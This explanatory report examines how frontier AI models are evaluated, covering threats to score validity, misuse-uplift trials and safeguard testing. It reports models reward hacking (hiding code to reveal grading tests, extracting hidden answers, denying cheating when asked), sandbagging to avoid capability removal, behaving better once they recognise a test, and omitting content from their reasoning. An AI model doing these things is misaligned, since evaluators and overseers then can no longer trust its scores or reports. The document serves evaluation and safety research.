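OpenAI's May 2026 playbook tries to prevent this confusion by asking outside testers to state which claim their test is meant to support. For claims about capability, they should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. For claims about safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack by a stated type of attacker. For comparisons between models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance.

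A standard harness can be suitable for comparing models but still understate what a model can do. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the useful parts of a long session as it grows, so a tester with a plainer harness would have underrated the model. When performance is still improving at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants evaluators to report the result as a lower bound.

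The playbook also lists five threats to the validity of a score. They don't all push it in the same direction:

| Threat | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring | Too high |
| Contamination | The model met the answers in training, or finds them during the test | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines to attempt the task | Too low |
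| Broken problems | Missing files, faulty tools or unfair scoring prevent a fair attempt | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms deliberately | Too low |

The threats that lower a model's score matter most to a developer trying to show that the model is harmless. Refusals are fairly easy to handle, since testers can count them or ask for a version of the model without the usual restrictions. Testers can find broken tasks by having people attempt them too, and METR pays skilled contractors to do most of its tasks. Sandbagging is much harder to handle. Threats that raise a score also cause trouble, because testers have to correct for them, and the correction can matter more than the test.

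### When the model cheats

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. It fits a logistic curve to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a simple form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

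Software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking before METR publishes a model's time horizon. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI reports in the playbook.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting the cheats as successes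 raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest figure. That is cautious for a company promoting its model's abilities, but less cautious as evidence of safety, because it may understate what the model can do. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The cheating is also evidence of skill, because a model that can get hidden tests out of a grading system has done a small piece of hacking.

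To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, METR fell back on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgement is sensible, but a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, which is the kind of model threshold tests are most needed to catch.

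METR's experience is not unusual. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations. AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A success therefore proves ability only if someone checks how the model succeeded, without relying on the model's own account.

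### Models that recognise the test

A model can sandbag only if it suspects it is being tested and has some reason to do badly. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, creates both conditions. It lets a model discover that a high score might lead the developer to remove the capability or block deployment, then compares the model's accuracy with and without this threat.

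Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 failed a test of this kind in 2025, underperforming to avoid losing capabilities so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, notes that AISI's work to the end of 2025 had found that models could sandbag when prompted, but no evidence that they did so spontaneously. The findings are compatible, since Apollo's scenario gave GPT-5 a motive to underperform.

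GPT-5.5 did much better. Given an incentive to score below 50%, it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI reports that it was the first of its models not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% of those without it. Some of the reasoning included the phrase "sandbagging/deception eval" to describe the test. GPT-5.5 may therefore have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

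The accuracy figure shows that GPT-5.5's good behaviour didn't depend on awareness that it wrote down. Even if every wrong answer fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would still have got more than 99% of those samples right. Its behaviour could still have depended on awareness that it didn't write down, which Apollo can't rule out by reading the reasoning.

It is already becoming difficult to compare how a model behaves when it considers that it might be under evaluation with how it behaves when it doesn't. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Considering it is not the same as believing it, and a sensible agent in an odd situation probably should consider it. But the remaining 4% of cases give testers almost nothing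 to use for comparison.

Anthropic has looked for test awareness in the same model's internal states. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read those states, to review transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the evidence connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 96%, which counts mere consideration. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a safety judgement depends far more on the size of the effect than on another count of suspicious transcripts.

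A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. peralice took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative. It also tested only cheating, and a model that stops cheating when it knows about a test won't necessarily hide its skill at hacking.

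### The argument that evaluations have fixed limits

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that poor test design is not the only cause of these problems. Testers measure what a model does, but they have no principled way to tell whether it could do better. Somebody may later find a better harness, prompt or method of further training. A model may also learn during a task. If it narrowly fails each component of an attack in testing, it might learn what it lacks from examples and documents that a user provides.

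Barnett and Thiergart think testing for misuse could work in principle, because testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, including access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. They can probably outperform amateurs but might not outperform a hostile state, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also judge that evaluations in 2024 were extremely likely to miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability.

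The argument is strongest for a misaligned model acting on its own, because the model decides how to use its abilities and may be much better at that than any tester. It might find attack routes that nobody thought of, or deliberately underperform on tests until it had an opportunity to do harm. Some researchers use honeypots, which are tests where a model appears to have a chance to do harm unseen. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but its absence doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the model may have recognised the trap.

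Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers can rely on warning signs. A developer typically looks for precursor capabilities, milder skills that it expects to appear before the dangerous ones, and assumes it can keep scaling up until it finds them. This approach fails if the dangerous skill follows the milder one before the next test, or if a single advance produces both at once. A model could also do serious harm during training or internal use, before anyone runs the tests meant for release.

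They conclude that evaluations should be neither the main basis for policy nor the only trigger for precautions. Part of their case would apply to any testing. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load, for example, but they can still certify it because they have a theory of how steel behaves under loads they haven't tested. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so even with more testing, a tester can't work out from a model's failure in one harness how it would do in a better one.

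### Pushing harder

The most obvious reply is to make testers try harder, and it is a strong one because many past surprises came from avoidably weak efforts. OpenAI now gives outside testers guidance on getting the best from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, the coding tool its customers use. Testers can also raise the budget until scores level off, or fine-tune a model on correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to hide a skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work where people can supply the examples, such as known software flaws. But it can't draw out an ability that no human has, because nobody could write the training examples.

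Harder testing also lets testers draw a more useful conclusion, about the least an attacker would have to spend. This follows from OpenAI's advice to report the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average for one success. If 1,000 attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%, so a success takes at least about 330 attempts on average. At $100 per attempt, that is more than $33,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang that expects to steal far more from a bank.

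This turns a claim that the model can't do something into an estimate of what doing it would take. The estimate holds only for attackers whose harness is no better than the tester's, and it suits some fields better than others. In hacking, software can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, so an attacker can leave the agent running. Someone trying to make a pathogen might need weeks of lab work to learn that one set of instructions was wrong.

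### Leaving a margin

Another response is to assume that testers will underestimate a model and to set the limit low enough to allow for it. Barnett and Thiergart themselves recommend "conservative red lines" for this reason. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5 in terms of automating AI research or replicating on its own. The judgement had a margin for error, since even double the upper estimate would be less than 12 hours.

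OpenAI makes a similar case about self-improvement. Its High threshold is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer, and the GPT-5.5 system card states that test results rule this out for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The hardest test consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The best of the three models compared solved 5.8% on single attempts. That is far from reliable, but one attempt per problem is a limited test, and an average can hide a few problems that the model solves every time.

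The margin a developer needs depends on how far off a test can be, which varied widely in the cases above. Reviewing GPT-5.4's runs for reward hacking halved its estimated time horizon. Using ten times as many tokens improved results on AISI's range by at most 59%. A new harness improved GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, so a margin wide enough for the first two cases would have been too narrow for this one.

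The margins below danger thresholds are also disappearing. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extended to 40 hours even when cheating counted as failure. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published around the beginning of 2025, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that within about a year, developers could no longer argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. His prediction was roughly right for cybersecurity, though a little early. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical threshold in September 2026, so it can't argue that the model is below that threshold.

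### Reading the reasoning

Testers can also look at how a model reached its answer. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem. Without them, Apollo would have seen little beyond GPT-5.5's near-perfect accuracy. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from these traces.

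METR found some reassurance in how GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and passed on reports of incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It credited the company's policy of not training against the contents of the model's reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. By this reasoning, a future model that looked much better behaved could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. That fear is reasonable, but it makes it hard for developers to draw a firm conclusion from either good or bad behaviour. Only evidence from inside the training process could show whether a model had improved or had just become better at hiding misbehaviour, and METR says that testing before deployment can't supply that evidence.

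The traces are also becoming less informative. AISI's December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that several of the properties that make models open to monitoring are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

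A model needs very little thought to get a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose, so this kind of sandbagging may leave no trace in its written reasoning. Deliberately failing a long cyberattack in a believable way takes more planning, which is more likely to show up in the text. At least for now, readable reasoning is therefore better evidence of whether a model is sandbagging on long agentic tasks than on quizzes.

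### What a failed test can support

Testing can't show that a model lacks a capability in every harness, at every budget and for every user. Barnett and Thiergart are right about this, and none of the replies refutes it. But a developer rarely needs proof that broad. To decide whether to offer a model to the public through its own servers, the developer needs to know whether people who might misuse the model could succeed at a price they would pay. Testers who have better access than those people, and who try hard to elicit the capability, can often answer that.

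To support the claim that a model lacks a capability, a report would have to be specific. It might state that a version of the model without refusals, using the best harness the testers could build, failed all 1,000 attempts at a task that human experts had completed. It would give the cost of each attempt and confirm that larger budgets had stopped producing more partial progress. Reviewers would also have read a sample of the runs and found no deliberate failure. Such a report would justify treating the model as a poor tool for ordinary criminals attempting that task. It would give much weaker grounds for confidence that the model couldn't help a state with its own experts, or anyone who can fine-tune stolen weights.

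The same report is much weaker evidence about a model that might act against its developer. What an attacker would have to spend is irrelevant in that case, and although the reviewers found nothing suspicious in the reasoning they sampled, the model may be able to hold back without writing its reasoning down. Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 is about the best evidence of this kind available, and it supports only the claim that one model did not visibly hold back on one set of tests.

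Even a good negative result goes out of date. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 100% with a better harness, although the model itself had not changed. A developer that releases a model because it failed a test has to repeat the test when someone publishes a better harness, and keep a way to restrict access if the model then passes.

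## How much does a model add to a real attack?

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous without showing how much more likely the model makes an attack. The attacker also has to get many other things right, and may already have another way to do what the model does.

### Working through a misuse pathway

Analysts estimate what a model adds by working through a misuse pathway stage by stage. They first specify an actor and a harm, because a student working alone and a state laboratory face very different obstacles. They then list the stages that actor would have to complete and estimate the chance of completing each one with existing tools, which lets them identify the bottleneck. Finally, they estimate every stage again, assuming the actor also has the model.

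In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno compares an actor's progress toward causing harm to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials, staff and access that the actor can use. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is for that actor to achieve, not how severe it would be.

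Take an invented attack with five stages. If an attacker has to complete them all, the chance of success is the product of the five separate chances:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Model helps with stage 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Model helps with stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
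| Model helps a little everywhere | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 2.5% |

Stage 2 is the bottleneck. Raising its probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the attacker's overall chance of success, while even perfect help with stage 1 would only double it. With stage 2 at 0.8, stage 5 is the weakest. If stage 5 depends on scarce materials, an even better model may add very little.

Analysts can easily pick the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer who decides that coming up with ideas is the hard part and clears a model that is bad at it, without testing for the other ways the model helps. An attacker can also combine two models, one for the ideas and one for the details. Analysts can also miss small improvements that add up. In the last row of the table, a model improves every stage by a fifth, which multiplies the total by 2.5 even though no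 single stage looks alarming.

### Where the multiplication fails

Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the chance of completing the whole attack only if each rate applies to people who have already completed the earlier stages. Rates from separate tests of beginners will usually give too low a result, because people who get through the early stages tend to be more capable. Suppose two stages each stop half of all beginners. If the failures are unrelated, 25% get through both, but if the same half fails each time, 50% do.

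Attackers may also get more than one try. With three independent attempts at stage 2, the chance of at least one success is 0.49 with existing tools and 0.99 with the model. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from about 2.4% to about 5%, so the model doubles the attacker's chances instead of quadrupling them, as it did with a single attempt. The realistic number of tries depends on the field. Hackers get many, while a failed physical attempt may use up the attacker's money or attract the police.

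Finally, there may be many attackers. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is one. If a model raises each person's chance to 4%, the expected number is four. If the model also leads another 100 people to try, each with the same 4% chance, the expected number is eight, and a trial that measures only one person's chances will miss that doubling. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harm, and their chances of success in real conditions. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed method and that any estimate involves a lot of judgement.

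### What to compare the model with

A model isn't responsible for an attack that was already possible, so the relevant figure is the difference between the estimates with and without it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes this marginal-risk approach in its 2025 guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Musheno asks what risk the model creates beyond the tools an actor already has. He wants evaluators to specify the harm, the actor and the bottleneck, and then the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also state which physical and human obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws for them to patch.

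The answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Anthropic compares its models with the internet, as the most easily accessible alternative, and defines success relative to the tools available in 2023. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection describes a small trial of whether its Beam model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a rival model already in use. (Reflection cautions that the study was not statistically significant.)

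Reflection's choice suits a decision about one release, since withholding Beam does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, risk can build up without anyone being responsible for it. If six successive models each improve an attacker's chances by 30%, together they improve them nearly fivefold. Anthropic similarly warns in its Claude Opus 4 system card that comparing each model with its predecessor can hide the crossing of an important threshold. A fixed baseline such as 2023 avoids that problem but overstates what holding back any single model would prevent, so a developer needs both comparisons.

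### Active Site's laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless material. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, and their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models.

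Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40% in the two groups, and calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a fourfold or fivefold effect, but weak evidence against a doubling.

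Some other results suggest modest help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Afterwards, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

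The models were less useful than their test scores had suggested, partly because of the users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices have trouble spotting such mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. Heavy users did no better than light users on the cell task.

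The trial also gave participants a laboratory, materials and other things a real attacker would have to obtain, and it never required them to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Laboratory skill is only part of what an attack requires, and forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

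### Trials of written plans

Most other trials test participants only on paper. They are cheaper and faster, and they can cover parts of an attack pathway that nobody could safely carry out. They were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

That trial appears in the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had basic internet resources and scored 25% ± 13%. The group that used a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53×. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, gave an uplift of 1.70×.

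Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 came in under the lower line, but Anthropic thought the result too close to rule out the need for its stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. This was a sensible call, because the trial could not have settled the matter. If both scores were at the extremes of their stated ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×. And with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift, so the 5× line was out of reach. (The system card also gives an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was out of reach too, since the gap could not exceed 0.75.)

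A score on a plan is also not a chance of success. Points for the different parts add up, while an attack fails if any essential part is wrong, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic's later trials count such errors directly. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail:

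| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Anthropic had set a group average below 1.8 errors as the threshold for a notable capability, and the Mythos Preview group averaged more than twice that. Its best protocol still had two fatal errors. The differences between models are harder to interpret. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than people with its successor, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days while the others had three, or perhaps by chance. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.5 is not much larger than Opus 4.5's advantage over its successor.

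In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the assisted novices, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

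The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that accuracy was 4.16 times as high. If 20% of the control group's answers are correct, the odds are one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 51%, or about 2.5 times as high. The 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 2.53 from Anthropic. The word "uplift" covers all these measures, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because it specifies neither the study design nor the quantity estimated.

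Readers can judge this only if developers publish enough detail, which they don't always do. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reports significant uplift, but its account of the chemical results gives neither group's scores. In 2025, researchers proposed a standard called STREAM to fill such gaps. It covers reports on chemical and biological tests, at first mainly benchmarks, and asks developers to disclose what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. For an uplift trial, that would have to include the size of each group, what the comparison group could use, and the scores with their uncertainty. Some details are too sensitive to publish, and Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results for that reason, but group averages rarely help an attacker.

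### Novices and experts

The trials with biologists point to a problem with studying only beginners. In the invented attack, help at stage 2 raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4%, a fourfold uplift. Suppose an expert starts with chances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 at the five stages, or about 26% overall, and the model raises stage 2 to 0.9. The expert's overall chance rises to 39%, which is an uplift of only 1.5× but a gain of 13 percentage points, compared with three for the novice. A developer that measures uplift as a ratio will worry about the novice, although helping the expert may be far more dangerous.

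How much experts gain is uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on the user's starting expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic ran a related test with a harmless task, designing a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, and had 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

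Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell which work was theirs. Neither exercise can properly measure uplift, because each had only five or six teams and all of them used the model. But the results suggest that a good model can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a scientist lacks. It helps less when users can't judge its answers. The testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

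### Misuse that developers have reported

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so a model can carry out much more of an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model also made things up, including login details that did not work.

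Evaluators would not have predicted this from a trial with novices, because the attackers already had skills, targets and infrastructure. They seem to have gained mainly labour, which let a few people attack many organisations at once. The number of attempts therefore matters at least as much as each attempt's chance of success. Musheno's list would have covered this gain, since he asks evaluators to measure speed and scale as well as the expertise an attacker needs.

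Models have been able to write fluent propaganda for years, but influence campaigns have a different bottleneck because, as CSIS points out, political influence also requires an audience. OpenAI's October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian campaigns fits this. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and officials had to deny some of the resulting claims. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of invented journalists. Their AI-written social media comments, which had no outlet behind them, attracted little attention.

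These reports show what real attackers chose to do, which no trial can, but they are a poor guide to how often misuse happens. A developer can report only the accounts it catches on its own service, and it learns nothing about people who run downloaded models. The reports also have no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the Russian operators would have forged their documents almost as well without ChatGPT.

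### Do trials come too late?

The models in Active Site's trial are now about a year and a half old. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers notes that developers launched four new frontier models during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year of dedicated work. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so a trial like this takes too long to inform the decision to release the model it tests.

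The objection is strongest against reassuring results. If mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, we would have little reason to expect newer ones to help less. The finding that they helped little may already be out of date, as the trials of written plans suggest. On Anthropic's acquisition task, uplift rose from 1.53× with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53× with Opus 4 within a few months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Better models should make fewer of the errors that held back Active Site's participants, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

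Faster tests don't solve the problem, because they were misleading in this case. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and most of the experts and forecasters who predicted Active Site's results expected much more uplift than the trial found. Without the trial, people would still be treating benchmark scores as a measure of what novices can do in a laboratory. The trial also showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which will remain useful after the tested models are outdated. Researchers can use that baseline to better judge the significance of a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial.

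The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on every release. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. The post also calls for researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams, which are harder to recruit and grade, and for developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a problem a few months after release. Like staged release, it therefore doesn't help with published weights or with harms too severe to allow even once.

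## Do safeguards and access limits hold?

In Active Site's laboratory trial, people used AI models without the usual safety classifiers, and Anthropic's trial with Opus 4 used a version with no safeguards. That was the right way to measure how much a model could help an attacker. But the public gets a model that refuses some requests, has filters around it, and is reached through an account that the developer can close. The help an attacker actually gets depends on how well those protections work.

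### Testing without safeguards and with them

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test every model both ways. A version without safeguards never refuses, so it reveals what someone could do after getting past every protection or stealing the weights. The version with safeguards is the one customers use, and testers attack it to find out how hard it is to get past them. Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, in which case they have to build the version without safeguards specially. Each combination of results points to a different decision:

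| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer as a service, and to publish the weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service, but not with published weights |
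| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer that runs only one of the tests can't tell which row applies to it. For example, Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked. Bowen and colleagues judged that this made it trivial for a malicious customer to remove the safeguards Google had tested.

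In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers compared some models that are now long out of date. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two equally risky. (The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used exam questions mild enough to avoid refusals.)

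The top two rows depend on testers not finding an ability, which they may have missed. "Refuses reliably" has a similar weakness, because testers can't try every attack, and Bowen and colleagues treat the harm that testers extract as a lower bound. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models with dangerous cybersecurity abilities, so under the table they can release those models only if the refusals are reliable. How much they can rely on the refusals depends on how hard someone tried to break them.

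### Stating a requirement that a test could fail

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan regular reassessments. They then decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or review it.

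Usage policies usually describe what users may not do, which gives a tester nothing to check. The institute advises developers to turn a rule such as "users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" into a statement of what the safeguards must prevent, and to specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this process for an imaginary developer whose model is dangerous without safeguards. It considers attackers who are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. To meet the safety requirement, the assistant must add no more than a fixed amount of expected harm per year.

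The developer then settles on the configuration it will test. The AI Security Institute describes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The imaginary developer has all three. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of weaknesses, and updates its defences every 24 hours. The version that the testers attack must be no better protected than the one the public will get, or the test will overstate how well the safeguards work.

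Testers whose accounts are repeatedly banned spend their time opening new ones and learn little about the filters. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

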